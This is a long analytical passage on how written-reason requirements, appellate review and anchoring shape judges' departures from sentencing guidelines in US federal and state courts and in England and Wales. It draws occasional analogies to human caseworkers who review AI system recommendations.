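The rebound after *Booker* is easier to interpret because the Commission counted the same way before and after it. Judge-initiated reductions rose by 7.0 points in drug cases and 8.1 points in firearms cases. The best evidence that the law was responsible is that judges moved one way in 2003 and back in 2005. A slow drift in attitudes might explain one of these changes, but it would have had to reverse at just the right time to explain both.

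Neither the PROTECT Act nor *Booker* isolates the effect of requiring written reasons. The Act combined that requirement with stricter appellate review, closer reporting and fewer permitted grounds for departing from the guidelines. *Booker* kept the requirement but removed many of the other constraints.

### How large the 2003 effect was

In *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, Freeborn and Hartmann (2010) compared sentences before and after the PROTECT Act, adjusting for differences between cases. They estimated that the Act reduced the probability of a downward departure by 5% and lengthened the average sentence by about two months.

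A 5% reduction could mean that judges granted one in 20 fewer departures, or that the share of defendants receiving one fell by five percentage points. Some arithmetic suggests the second reading is right. The Commission found that a judge-initiated reduction took 17 to 21 months off the bottom of the range on average. Suppose 14% of defendants were receiving one before the Act. If judges stopped granting a twentieth of these reductions, 0.7% of defendants would lose about 20 months each, and the average sentence would rise by only about four days. If 5% of all defendants lost their reduction, the average would rise by a month. That is still short of two months but much closer, and judges may also have chosen higher sentences within the range or granted smaller reductions. Five points is also very close to the 4.8-point fall in drug cases on the consistent definition.

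The unadjusted averages show the same pattern. The average sentence rose from 49 months in the *Koon* period to 53 months under the Act, while the average bottom of the range rose only from 58 to 59. The gap between the two narrowed by three months, then widened by three after *Booker*.

The main weakness of any such estimate is that the Act applied to every federal judge from the same day, leaving no judges under the old rule for comparison. Some prosecutors also changed their habits in the same months, and the estimate would include the effect of that change. In September 2003 the Attorney General issued new principles for fast-track programmes, in which defendants plead guilty early in return for a shorter sentence.

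It is doubtful that Congress needed to act. Schanzenbach (2005), in *Have Federal Judges Changed Their Sentencing Practices?*, found that the evidence for tightening the rule was weak. The Commission's reclassification supports this, because a large minority of the overrides Congress was reacting to involved some benefit to the prosecution. A rule aimed at disobedient judges was therefore partly a response to plea bargaining. An agency considering a stricter rule could make the same mistake if, for example, its software logs every change to a recommendation as a reviewer's override, including corrections that the system's operators requested.

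### Judges became more alike, but their reductions stayed the same size

Congress wanted uniformity as well as fewer departures, and uniformity seems to have increased for a short time. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Spread of Non-Government Sponsored Below Range Sentences by Circuit and District* (2012) compares judges in the same federal district, who are likely to see similar cases and deal with the same prosecutors. Judges' rates of judge-initiated reductions moved closer together in 64 of the 94 districts under the PROTECT Act. They moved apart in 80 districts after *Booker*, and further apart in 53 after *Gall*.

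These counts come from plots of each judge's rate, without a formal test, and in some districts the Commission couldn't tell which way the spread had changed. The spread also shrinks automatically when all judges override less. If one judge reduces 30% of sentences and another reduces 10%, and both halve their rates, the gap falls from 20 points to 10, though the first judge still reduces sentences three times as often. Some of the convergence therefore probably just reflected the fall in overrides, and some came from the new way of counting, which removed fast-track deals from the judges' figures.

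It's also unclear how much the later divergence mattered to defendants. The Massachusetts Federal Public Defender Office (2012) cites research by Ulmer, Light and Kramer on how much of the variation in sentence length comes from differences between districts. The share was 6.6% before the PROTECT Act, 5.8% after it, 5.2% after *Booker* and 6.3% after *Gall*. Defenders had an interest in showing that greater discretion did no harm. These figures also compare districts, whereas the Commission's plots compare judges within a district. But the two findings are compatible, because even in the *Gall* period judges granted reductions on their own initiative to only about one defendant in six. Judges could therefore differ widely in how often they did so without much effect on the overall variation in sentence length.

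The size of the reductions hardly changed with the law. When judges went below the range on their own initiative, they took off about 40% of the minimum in all four periods. This is a little surprising, because a judge has to write reasons for a three-month departure as well as a three-year one. A heavier duty to give reasons should therefore discourage small departures first, which should have made the average departure under the PROTECT Act larger.

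One explanation is that judges gave up small and large departures in similar proportions, perhaps because stricter appeals made large ones especially likely to be reversed. Another is that judges choose the size of a departure by habit once they have decided that a case is exceptional. The averages can't show which explanation is right. They also can't show whether judges gave up their weakest departures, because the size of a reduction doesn't reliably indicate how good the reason for it was.

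*Gall* provides a second test, because it required judges to give more justification for larger deviations. If that had been a real burden, reductions should have become smaller after 2007. But for crimes as a whole they stayed near 40%, measured from the bottom of the range. In 2012 the U.S. Sentencing Commission recommended that Congress write this requirement into law, which suggests that it didn't think the existing version was working. Part of the problem was that only a small percentage of sentences were appealed, usually by the defendant, so a judge who gave an unusually low sentence with little explanation was unlikely to be challenged.

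### Judges moved to the easier kind of override

After *Booker*, judges could leave the range by a variance as well as by a departure. They soon preferred the variance, which can rest on factors as broad as the defendant's history or the need for deterrence. About a third of judge-initiated reductions relied at least partly on a departure in fiscal 2007, and a fifth did in fiscal 2011. In fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, judge-initiated downward departures made up 1.4% of all sentences and judge-initiated downward variances 17.2%.

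Appeals courts contributed to this. The Seventh Circuit declared departures obsolete. The Ninth Circuit pointed out in *United States v. Mohamed* that reviewing them was a waste of time, since a judge whose departure was faulty could impose the same sentence again as a variance.

A similar thing could happen in any office that has more than one way to change a recommendation. Suppose caseworkers have to write a page to override an AI system's refusal of a claim but can send the claim back for "further information" with one click. They will sometimes request information instead of overriding, so the recorded override rate will fall even though they trust the system no more than before.

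Counting only departures in the federal data would be just as misleading. Variances have largely replaced departures, so leaving them out would make it look as if judges had almost stopped disagreeing with the guidelines. In fiscal 2025, the prosecution objected to about half of the judge-initiated downward variances. In those cases judges overrode both the guidelines and the government's lawyers, and they still had to explain their decisions.

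### The national rate depends heavily on the mix of cases

The within-range rate for fiscal 2025 was 51.5%, close to the 53.9% of the *Gall* period. This similarity doesn't show that little changed in between, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. In fiscal 2025, immigration cases made up 38% of the caseload, and judges stayed within the range in 69.8% of them, compared with 40.3% of all other cases.

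If judges had made the same decisions but immigration cases had made up a fifth of the total, roughly their share under the PROTECT Act, the national within-range rate would have been about 46%. Each ten-point rise in the immigration share by itself adds about three points to that rate.

The national within-range rate held steady because a growing number of immigration cases, which mostly ended within the recommended range, offset a large decline in the rate for other types of crime. Under the drug trafficking guidelines, the rate fell from 47.8% in the *Gall* period to 29% in fiscal 2025. Under the main firearms guideline, it fell from 62.9% to 49%. Judges and prosecutors were moving away from the recommended ranges in these drug and firearms cases.

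The rate can also change substantially while the duty to give reasons stays the same. It fell to 41.9% in fiscal 2022, then rose by nearly ten points in three years, more than the 7.5-point change in drug cases during the PROTECT Act period. Case mix can't explain the whole rise, because immigration's share would have had to grow by more than 30 points. Anyone who introduced a new override rule in 2022 and checked the national rate in 2025 would have seen a large apparent effect, even if the rule had done nothing.

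Differences between districts are larger still. Excluding the Northern Mariana Islands, which had 17 cases, the within-range rate in fiscal 2025 ran from 11.8% in Northern California to 76.4% in Western Texas. Case mix explains some of this gap, since Western Texas lies on the Mexican border. Prosecutors' decisions explain some of it too. Southern California is also on the border, but its within-range rate was only 27.4% because nearly half of its defendants received a fast-track reduction, which Western Texas rarely granted. Despite its lower within-range rate, Southern California had a smaller share of variances than Western Texas (10.3% of sentences versus 21.0%).

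The difference between two districts in Georgia is harder to explain. Judges sentenced 75.0% of defendants within the range in Southern Georgia and 35.1% in Northern Georgia, though neither district is on the border with Mexico and both are under the same appeal court. Their cases and prosecutors may differ, but judges in both have the same duty to give reasons. Whatever effect that duty has on overrides, it leaves plenty of room for local habits to influence how often judges sentence within the range.

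### What continued adherence after 2005 shows

The guidelines have been advisory for two decades, and judges still impose about half of all sentences within them. This can look like proof of deference, because judges are free to depart from the guidelines but must give reasons when they do, whereas following them only requires ticking a box on a form.

Judges may stay close to the range for more ordinary reasons. They must still calculate it correctly first, and an appeal court may send the case back if they get it wrong. Many appeal courts presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. Lawyers negotiate pleas with the range in mind, so it may already reflect a bargain that both sides accept. A judge may also have settled a disputed fact in a way that produced a tolerable range. In many cases, the judge may simply think the recommended sentence is about right.

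Some evidence suggests that judges consider whether a guideline is sound before following it. If they stayed within the range only to avoid the effort of explaining themselves, they would do so about equally often whatever they thought of the guideline, but they don't. For child pornography offences other than production, new laws and guideline amendments helped to raise the average minimum from 36 months in the *Koon* period to 115 months in the *Gall* period. By the *Gall* period, judges were going below the range on their own initiative in 44.0% of these cases and staying within it in 41.1%. In firearms cases, where the guidelines had changed much less, the figures were 21.1% and 62.9%. When Congress and the U.S. Sentencing Commission reduced the penalties for crack cocaine, within-range sentences became more common between fiscal 2010 and 2011, and judge-initiated reductions became less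 common. The Commission cautiously suggests that the lower penalties may have been the cause.

So judges with the same duty to explain overrode most often where they had the most reason to object. We should expect this pattern in a working system of review, but it doesn't show that they overrode often enough.

The same child pornography cases are also evidence that the recommendation strongly influenced judges. As the average recommended minimum rose from 36 to 115 months, the average sentence rose from 34 to 93, so judges went along with most, but not all, of the increase. Some of the rise must reflect more serious offences and mandatory minimum sentences, which judges can't ignore. But if 34 months was about right for a typical case in the late 1990s, it's hard to believe that judges would have nearly tripled it without guidelines. Judges may anchor on the recommended number even when they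 feel free to reject it.

Average sentences can rise and fall with average guideline minimums even if the guidelines don't influence judges. If defendants commit worse crimes one year, the guidelines recommend longer sentences, and judges who had never seen the guidelines would impose longer sentences too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission treats the close relationship between the two averages as a measure of the guidelines' influence, but the comparison is informative only when the recommendation changes and the crimes don't.

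Adherence also can't show whether judges were right, because nobody can check a sentence against a correct answer. The closest substitute is to ask whether judges treated similar defendants alike. After adjusting for factors such as the type of offence and the guideline minimum, the Commission found Black men received longer sentences than white men, and the gap was widest in the *Gall* period, when judges had the most freedom. This might mean that stricter rules had been limiting biased overrides. But the Commission lacked data on other factors judges legitimately consider, including a defendant's employment history and past violence, and it warned against treating the result as proof of bias.

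Finally, many judges in 2005 had spent years under binding ranges, and so had the lawyers who appeared before them. Overrides rose after *Booker* and again after *Gall*, and by 2025 within-range sentences in drug and firearms cases were much rarer still. Habits formed under the old rule seem to have outlasted it by many years. An agency that makes overrides easier after discouraging them may therefore see little change at first, but this wouldn't show that its reviewers agree with the system.

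## Finding out whether explanation, review or reporting changes behaviour

Because the PROTECT Act changed several things at once, the fall in overrides after 2003 can't show whether judges were responding to the written reasons, the stricter appeals, the closer reporting or the narrower grounds for departing. Other guideline systems combine these measures differently, and comparing them suggests that judges respond more to limits on when they may depart, enforced by an appeal court, than to having to write down a reason. The evidence for this is moderate, and there is hardly any on reporting by itself.

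### Three systems and how each one counts

Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary. A judge who sentences outside the range must write the reason on a worksheet, which goes to the state's sentencing commission, but no court will review the decision. *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing Following Blakely* (Pfaff, 2006) quotes the statute, which bars appeals over a failure to follow "any or all" of its provisions, so a judge could apparently leave the reason blank without putting the sentence at risk.

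Minnesota's sentencing guidelines are presumptive, meaning judges must follow them unless they have "substantial and compelling" reasons not to. A judge who departs from them must state those reasons on the record and report them to the state's sentencing commission, and an appeal court can reverse the sentence. In England and Wales, a statute requires courts to follow the relevant guideline unless doing so would be against the interests of justice.

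| | Virginia | Minnesota | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| When judges may depart | Whenever they choose | For substantial and compelling reasons | When following the guideline would be against the interests of justice |
| Appeal against a departure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Latest official rate | 81.4% agreement (year to June 2025) | 71.5% without a departure (2024) | No current national rate |
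| What counts as following the guideline | Recommended type of sentence and length, with some allowances | Recommended type of sentence and length | A sentence anywhere in the range for the whole offence |

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* covers 17,867 cases. Judges went below the recommendation in 9.6% of them and above it in 9.0%. The commission leaves out 4,267 cases in which the court deferred its findings. It counts a sentence within 5% of the range as agreement, as it does some sentences of time already served when the guidelines recommended a short jail term. The commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* treats all the offences that one judge sentences together as a single event, so five burglaries sentenced together count once.

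Minnesota judges departed from the state's sentencing guidelines in 28.5% of cases, up from 13% in 1981, according to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2024 Sentencing Practices Report* (2026). The commission counts a departure if the judge changes the length of the sentence or the choice between prison and probation. Most of the disagreement is over whether to send people to prison. The guidelines recommended prison for 5,407 people, and judges did not send 2,211 of them (41%) there.

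The English measure is much looser. The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for England and Wales, surveyed Crown Court judges from October 2010 until 2015. Its *Crown Court Sentencing Survey* (2013) reports the share of sentences within the "offence range", separately for guidelines such as assault and burglary. That range runs from the lightest sentence for the least serious version of an offence to the heaviest for the most serious. Suppose a guideline recommends up to six months for the least serious version and three to five years for the most serious. A judge who gave four years for the least serious version would have rejected the recommendation but stayed within the offence range. Even a very high rate on this measure would therefore be weak evidence that judges follow the guidelines in individual cases.

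### Why Virginia's higher rate proves little

Judges agree with sentencing guidelines about ten percentage points more often in Virginia, where nobody can appeal a departure, than in Minnesota, where an appeal court can reverse one. The two states count agreement differently, and a single Virginia rule is enough to explain the gap, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to keep judges within the recommended range.

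Since July 2021, a Virginia judge who finds that the defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial assistance can tick a box that lowers the minimum of the recommended sentencing range. A minimum of three years or less drops to zero, and a longer one drops by half. Judges ticked the box in 17.8% of cases. In just over half of those, or about 9% of all cases, the change turned a downward departure into agreement. If those cases still counted as departures, Virginia's agreement rate would be about 72%, almost the same as Minnesota's.

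Judges in Minnesota also cite remorse or acceptance of responsibility, but there it is one of the most common reasons for *departing*. The same view of a defendant can therefore count as disagreement in Minnesota's statistics and as agreement in the other state's.

Virginia's published agreement rate has stayed near 80% for more than a decade, although the 2021 rule should have raised it. Perhaps judges' agreement with the original ranges was already falling. The lower minimum may also have encouraged some judges to give shorter sentences than they would have before. Either way, reviewers' behaviour can change while the agreement rate stays steady.

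The departure rate also depends on how wide the recommended ranges are. Virginia's commission describes its ranges as relatively broad, to leave judges some discretion. Among sentences that fell within a range recommending more than six months, 76% were below the midpoint. If the commission raised the bottom of every range to the midpoint, about three-quarters of those sentences would become departures even if judges made the same decisions. Illinois prescribed ranges so wide that Pfaff grouped it with the states that had no guidelines.

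Virginia's guidelines also started close to existing practice. The Virginia General Assembly's *A Bill to amend and reenact § 17.1-805* reproduces the original method, which began with the time that similar offenders released from 1988 onwards had actually served. Virginia set much longer terms for violent offenders, but its recommendations for nonviolent offenders with no violent record still reflect past practice. Reviewers will agree more often with a system that copies their old decisions, so they would also agree more often with an AI system trained on their own office's files.

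Agreement varies more within Virginia than between the two states. It ranges from 63.3% in the Arlington circuit to 89.7% in the Radford area, though both have the same rule on reasons and the same bar on appeals. The commission suggests that unusual cases and the availability of local alternatives to prison explain part of this. With so much variation under one rule, we can't infer much about the rules from a ten-point gap between states with different crimes, ranges and plea bargains.

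### What happened when states changed their rules

Following a state before and after a change is more informative, since many of its local habits stay the same. Pfaff did this with prison records from 14 states between 1989 and 2000, a period when Missouri and Virginia adopted voluntary guidelines and Ohio and Michigan adopted binding ones. Pfaff measured how far each prisoner's sentence was from the state's average for the same offence. If the average for arson was ten years, sentences of seven and 13 years would each be three years from it.

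Across all 14 states, voluntary guidelines reduced this variation by as much as 35% for violent crimes and 21% for property crimes. Binding guidelines reduced it by as much as 57% for violent crimes and 54% for property crimes. So voluntary guidelines seemed to achieve a good part of the reduction that binding ones did, and appeals and restricted grounds for departure could account for the difference.

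These estimates depend heavily on the method, though. When Pfaff used only the four states that changed their rules, variation in sentences for violent crimes fell by about 9% under voluntary guidelines and 39% under binding ones. When he used all 14 states and adjusted for trends within each state, voluntary guidelines sometimes showed the larger reduction. In one version, variation for violent crimes fell by 6.6 months under voluntary guidelines and 3.3 months under binding ones, though the voluntary result was not statistically significant at the usual level.

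The Virginia result also depends on which date is used. Virginia introduced voluntary guidelines in 1991 and revised them in 1995, the year it abolished parole. Pfaff uses 1995 and argues that 1991 would understate the effect, but concedes that the estimated effect of voluntary guidelines is close to zero with the earlier date. Only two states adopted each kind of guidelines, so any other reform in one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the guidelines. The records also lack defendants' criminal histories and leave out everyone who avoided prison, which is where most of Minnesota's disagreement is. And Pfaff measured consistency rather than compliance, so judges who all departed from the guidelines in the same way would still count as more consistent.

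Alabama provides a better test because it used both kinds of guideline in turn. It had no guidelines until October 2006, when it introduced voluntary ones for a list of common offences. Judges had to confirm on the record that they had considered the guidelines worksheet, but they could ignore its recommendation without penalty and largely without risk of appeal. In October 2013 the state made the guidelines presumptive for nonviolent drug and property offences, which meant judges could depart from them only by identifying a recognised aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

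Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, analysed 221,934 sentences by 355 Alabama judges, using offences outside the guidelines as a comparison group. The average sentence fell by about seven months when the voluntary guidelines were introduced, and by almost two further years when they became presumptive. The voluntary guidelines had no significant effect on the harshest or most lenient quarter of judges, but the presumptive guidelines affected every group, and the harshest judges most. The presumptive guidelines also narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants' total sentences by about eight months, while the voluntary ones had no clear effect on it.

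Voluntary guidelines seem to have influenced judges with middling views but not those with strong ones. The judges with strong views are of most interest to anyone drafting an override rule, because they include both those who override too readily and those with the firmest grounds for objecting. The presumptive rule did influence them, but the study doesn't show whether the sentences they gave under it were better than the ones they would otherwise have given.

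This is the best of the state evidence. When Edwards and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rules had changed in other years, they found little sign of an effect in those years. But prosecutors may have changed their plea offers, and judges might have resisted more if the presumptive rule had covered violent crimes. Colquitt also chairs the commission that wrote the guidelines. The worksheets stayed broadly the same in 2013, but the legislature restricted the grounds for departing when it began requiring judges to identify one, so the study can't separate the effects of those two changes.

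### Changing the facts instead of the sentence

A judge who can't easily depart from a sentencing range can sometimes change the range by making a different finding of fact. Suppose a probation officer attributes 41 grams of a drug to a defendant with no record, which puts the offence at level 22 and the range at 41 to 51 months. The judge doubts the evidence and finds that the amount was 39 grams, which lowers the offence to level 20 and the range to 33 to 41 months. A sentence of 36 months would have been an override of the first range, but it is within the second, so the judge doesn't have to justify a departure. An appeal court will normally defer to the trial judge on the weight of the drugs.

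Schanzenbach and Tiller (2007), in *Strategic Judging Under the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, argue that judges can reach the sentence they prefer through fact findings like this, which are harder to review than open departures. According to Edwards and colleagues, Schanzenbach and Tiller found that judges appointed by Democrats gave lower sentences for serious crimes than judges appointed by Republicans. Judges' own preferences evidently affected sentences despite the guidelines, but this difference alone doesn't show how, since lenient judges could also have departed openly more often.

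If judges do use fact findings in this way, they should have done so more after 2003, when the PROTECT Act made open departures riskier. Freeborn and Hartmann examined federal sentences from 1999 to 2004 and found no evidence that judges adjusted sentences to get round the new law.

The two studies are compatible. Judges may already have been resolving doubtful facts in favour of their preferred sentence before 2003, which would have left little room to do it more. In many cases the facts aren't in doubt, or the lawyers have already agreed on them. Freeborn and Hartmann also had less than two years of data after the change, and judges may have needed longer to adapt. Judges probably didn't use fact findings to get around the 2003 change enough to cancel much of the fall in departures.

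It would be a bigger problem in an office where reviewers can edit the data the AI system uses. A caseworker who thinks a refusal is wrong could reclassify some of the claimant's income, run the system again and accept the new recommendation, and the log would record an agreement. Virginia's worksheet in effect allows this officially, because a finding of remorse changes the range before the commission checks whether the judge followed it.

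### What the recorded reasons contain

Federal judges record their reasons on the statement of reasons form, and a version revised by the Commission and the courts took effect on 1 November 2025. Citizen Portal's *U.S. Sentencing Commission revises Statement of Reasons form* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a Commission training session, describes eight sections. Most are for the facts of the case, such as the guideline range, any mandatory minimum, the plea agreement and restitution. The sixth is for sentences outside the guideline range. One part covers help given to prosecutors, and the other lists further reasons, grouped under headings such as the circumstances of the offence and the history of the defendant. The judge ticks all that apply and adds details where prompted. The eighth is blank space for longer explanations.

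The main change to the form in 2025 was the removal of departures, except those for defendants who help prosecutors, to match the new guidelines. Counts of departures from before and after the change aren't comparable, so a fall after 2025 won't mean that judges are following the guidelines more closely.

The form also records some of the fact findings just described. Its first section has boxes to show which parts of the probation officer's calculation the judge changed, and the training session used a drug quantity as one example. A researcher could check whether judges who rarely override change the calculation unusually often. An agency could similarly record every edit a reviewer makes to an AI system's inputs before accepting its recommendation.

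A member of the Commission's staff told the session that courts send in 99.9% of the documents they should. That is an impressive rate of delivery, but no published study seems to have tested how much a reader can learn from the reasons on the federal forms, or whether two judges who tick the same box mean the same thing.

The states' records suggest some likely problems. Virginia's commission could not identify a reason for 337 downward departures and 284 upward ones. That is between 17% and 19% of all departures, depending on which of the two totals in its report is used. The most common reasons for going below the range included "judicial discretion", which only repeats that the judge was free to do so, and the acceptance of a plea agreement, which doesn't explain why the lawyers agreed on that sentence. Minnesota's commission received the judge's reasons, the prosecutor's position or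 both for 92% of departures. The most common reason there for choosing probation over prison was that the defendant was suitable for probation.

Maryland, which also has voluntary guidelines, only requested written explanations. Judges supplied them in about a quarter of cases, according to a 2001 state report that Pfaff cites. Judges evidently give written reasons more often when required to than when asked, even in Virginia, where a judge who ignores the requirement faces no appeal. But if Virginia's judges can meet the requirement by writing "judicial discretion", it is too light a burden to explain why they stay within the range four times out of five.

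### Why review looks more important than writing

The best evidence for separating the effect of explanation from that of review comes from the federal courts. Judges overrode the sentencing guidelines more often after *Booker*, even though they still had to write reasons, so the duty to write reasons was not enough to keep overrides down. But the increase doesn't show whether the binding range or the stricter appeals had kept them down before.

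*Gall* comes closer to isolating the effect of appeals, because the guidelines were already advisory by 2007. It made appeals more deferential while calling for more explanation of large deviations. Judge-initiated reductions then rose by about six percentage points in both drug and firearms cases, whereas they should have stayed level or fallen if having to write explanations were the main deterrent. *Kimbrough* makes this inference slightly less certain, because it was decided the same day and allowed judges to reject a guideline on policy grounds. Some of the rise may also have been a delayed response to *Booker*.

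Studies also found that sentences differed more between judges after *Booker*. Edwards and colleagues describe a study by Yang (2014) of federal defendants assigned to judges at random. Drawing a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.8 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.9 months afterwards. Scott (2010) found that the gaps between judges in the federal court in Massachusetts widened after *Booker*, and that this effect doubled after the 2007 rulings. Judges had to give written reasons throughout, so the duty did not stop their personal views from mattering more.

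In Minnesota, it is much harder for judges to sentence above the guidelines than below them. Since *Blakely*, a jury normally has to find any fact that would justify a higher sentence, while a judge alone can justify a lower one. Judges went above the guidelines in about 1% of cases in 2024 and below them in about 27%. In Virginia, where judges can depart in either direction without a jury, the two rates were nearly equal. The gap in Minnesota may exist because judges there think the guidelines are too harsh, but its size suggests that a very heavy burden does deter overrides.

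Ordinary appeals are a much lighter burden, and they work only if somebody wants to appeal. In Minnesota, only 1% to 2% of sentences are appealed. When judges there chose probation over a recommended prison term, they reported that the prosecutor had supported the decision or not objected in 64% of cases, and objected in only 14%. Most of these judges had little reason to fear reversal. A caseworker who overrides an AI system to grant a claim would also have little reason to fear it, because the claimant won't complain. Unless a supervisor checks such decisions, only refusals will be reviewed.

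A drafter can be fairly confident that restricting the grounds for an override and giving someone the power to reverse it will reduce overrides more than requiring the kind of written reason that judges give. It is much less clear which of those two measures matters more, because Alabama and the federal system mostly changed them together. The effect of reporting is even harder to assess, because none of these systems changed its reporting rules without changing other things too. Pfaff suggests that Virginia's judges may follow the guidelines partly because the legislature decides whether they keep their jobs. If so, a report on their departures from the guidelines could threaten their jobs.

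The findings also do not show that writing reasons is harmless for other reviewers. A caseworker who must write a full page while other claims wait faces a far heavier burden than the forms in Virginia or the federal courts impose.

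## Separating the duty from anchoring on the recommended number

In the guideline systems described so far, judges see a recommended sentence before they choose their own. That number could influence them even if they didn't have to explain a departure, because people's numerical judgments tend to shift towards a number they have just seen. Psychologists call this anchoring. Experiments show that it affects judges, probably to a moderate degree, so some of the agreement that seems to come from reluctance to write reasons may come from anchoring.

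As with automation bias, the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the guidelines recommend at least 46 months for a robbery. One judge thinks 36 months is right but imposes 46 to avoid writing an explanation. Another judge would also have chosen 36 without the guidelines but, having seen the range, believes 46 is right. The court's records would look the same for both, but abolishing the duty to give reasons would change only the first judge's sentence.

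### Two accounts of anchoring

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring. Students spun a wheel rigged to stop at a high or a low number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw the high number gave much higher estimates.

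Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, move away from it until they reach an answer that seems acceptable, and stop too soon. Suppose a judge would accept any sentence between 30 and 45 months for a robbery. The judge would come down from a recommendation of 57 months and stop at 45, or go up from a recommendation of 20 months and stop at 30. If this account is right, more effort should reduce anchoring, because a judge who kept adjusting would get closer to the middle of the range.

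The second account is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To decide whether a number could be right, people think of evidence that fits it. A judge considering 57 months thinks of the gun and the frightened cashier, while a judge considering 20 months thinks of the guilty plea and the clean record. Even if both reject the number, they choose a sentence with those facts foremost in mind. Effort alone may not help a judge who is working from a lopsided set of facts. Looking for reasons the number is wrong should help more, and it did in an experiment on used-car prices by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, which Rachlinski and colleagues cite.

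Neither account explains everything. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor, which counts against the first account. Rachlinski and colleagues favour a third, in which a number changes how people use the scale. In one experiment, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but not when they estimated it in grand pianos. Similarly, a judge who sees a high number might think a robbery no more serious than before but still translate that seriousness into more months.

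These accounts apply most directly to recommendations that are numbers, such as sentences, risk scores and payments. A recommendation to refuse a benefits claim has no number to anchor on, though a caseworker who reads it first may still find it easier to think of reasons for refusing.

### Experiments with judges and lawyers

*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on anchoring in sentencing. The researchers gave 52 German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to always total either three or nine. The participants rolled the dice, said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled nine gave just under eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave just over five.

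In two other experiments in the same paper, with 42 and 39 participants, the suggested sentence came from an irrelevant source or was one participants knew was random. Both numbers still influenced the sentences participants gave, and legal experience did not reduce the effect. *Anchoring Effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes another study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months.

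Anchoring also affects awards of money. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked American federal magistrate judges how much to award a man badly injured by a delivery truck. Half of them first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rightly rejected the motion, but they then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion.

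In 2015, Rachlinski and colleagues reported experiments with more than 600 trial judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. Three of the experiments tested whether a number, a unit or an unrelated case could change a judge's decision:

| Judges | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 131 American judges | Whether they sentenced a killer in months or in years | 5.5 years on average in months, 9.7 in years |
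| 112 Canadian judges | Whether a reminder gave the exact legal cap on damages for pain and suffering | Median award of $57,500 without it, $85,000 with it |
| 58 new New York judges | Whether they heard of a $750,000 cap on damages | Median award of $100,000 without it, $250,000 with it |
| 75 American military judges | Whether they sentenced a minor threat before an unrelated killing | 6.7 years for the killing if the threat came first, 8.5 if it came second |

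The order of the two cases had a weaker effect on civilian judges. In Arizona and the Netherlands, judges gave longer sentences for a minor assault if they had just sentenced a killer, but sentencing the assault first made no significant difference to the sentence for the killing. This may be because judges have firmer views about serious crimes, or because the law gives them less discretion in sentencing those crimes.

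Given the result for months and years, an agency that changes the units on its override form could change the decisions reviewers enter, even if the AI system's recommendations stay the same. Anyone comparing decisions before and after such a change would have to allow for this effect.

The fourth experiment tested whether comparison cases reduce anchoring. Judges in Ohio decided how much to award a teacher who had lost an arm, and some heard the teacher mention an award from a television court show. The median award was $500,000 when the teacher mentioned $150,000, $750,000 when the teacher mentioned no figure, and $1 million when the teacher mentioned $10 million. Other judges also read about three real awards for injuries ranging from a lost thumb to quadriplegia with brain damage. Among these judges, the high figure no longer affected the median, but the low one still reduced it by $250,000.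 Reading about the real awards also raised awards overall, so the comparison cases had become anchors themselves. If an agency shows reviewers similar past cases beside an AI recommendation, those cases may also anchor the reviewers' decisions.

### How large the effect is

These experiments were mostly small, and journals are more likely to publish striking results. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. Seeing an anchor moved the average decision by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none. Decisions made after a high anchor and after a low one differed by 0.91 standard deviations.

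They then checked for publication bias using trim-and-fill, which looks for a shortage of small studies with weak results and estimates the average as if those studies had been published. It suggested that 14 results were missing from each group and reduced the effects to 0.40 and 0.62. If decisions followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 would mean that about 66% of people who saw a high anchor chose a higher number than the average person who saw none, compared with 50% if there were no anchoring. The correction is uncertain because trim-and-fill works poorly when studies differ as much as these do.

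Legal training didn't offer much protection against anchoring. The effect of seeing an anchor was 0.49 for legal professionals and 0.64 for laypeople, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bystranowski and colleagues also checked whether anchoring is stronger when people first have to say whether the right answer is above or below the anchor, a comparison similar to the one a reviewer makes when required to click "accept" or "override". They found no clear difference, so removing those buttons but leaving the number on the screen would probably not help much.

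Later and broader work supports the basic anchoring effect but suggests that some forms of it are weak. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results from all fields and found an average effect of 0.83, which remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent for numbers that people merely happened to see. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell and noted that later studies had found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones.

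The reviewer's job is to consider the AI system's recommendation, so it is not an incidental number. The most relevant recent test is probably *Combined Anchoring* (2021), a preregistered study in which 475 German law students read a detailed case file with sentence recommendations from the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations influenced the students' sentences, and their order made no difference. The data best fitted the idea that some students anchored on the prosecution's number and others on the defence's.

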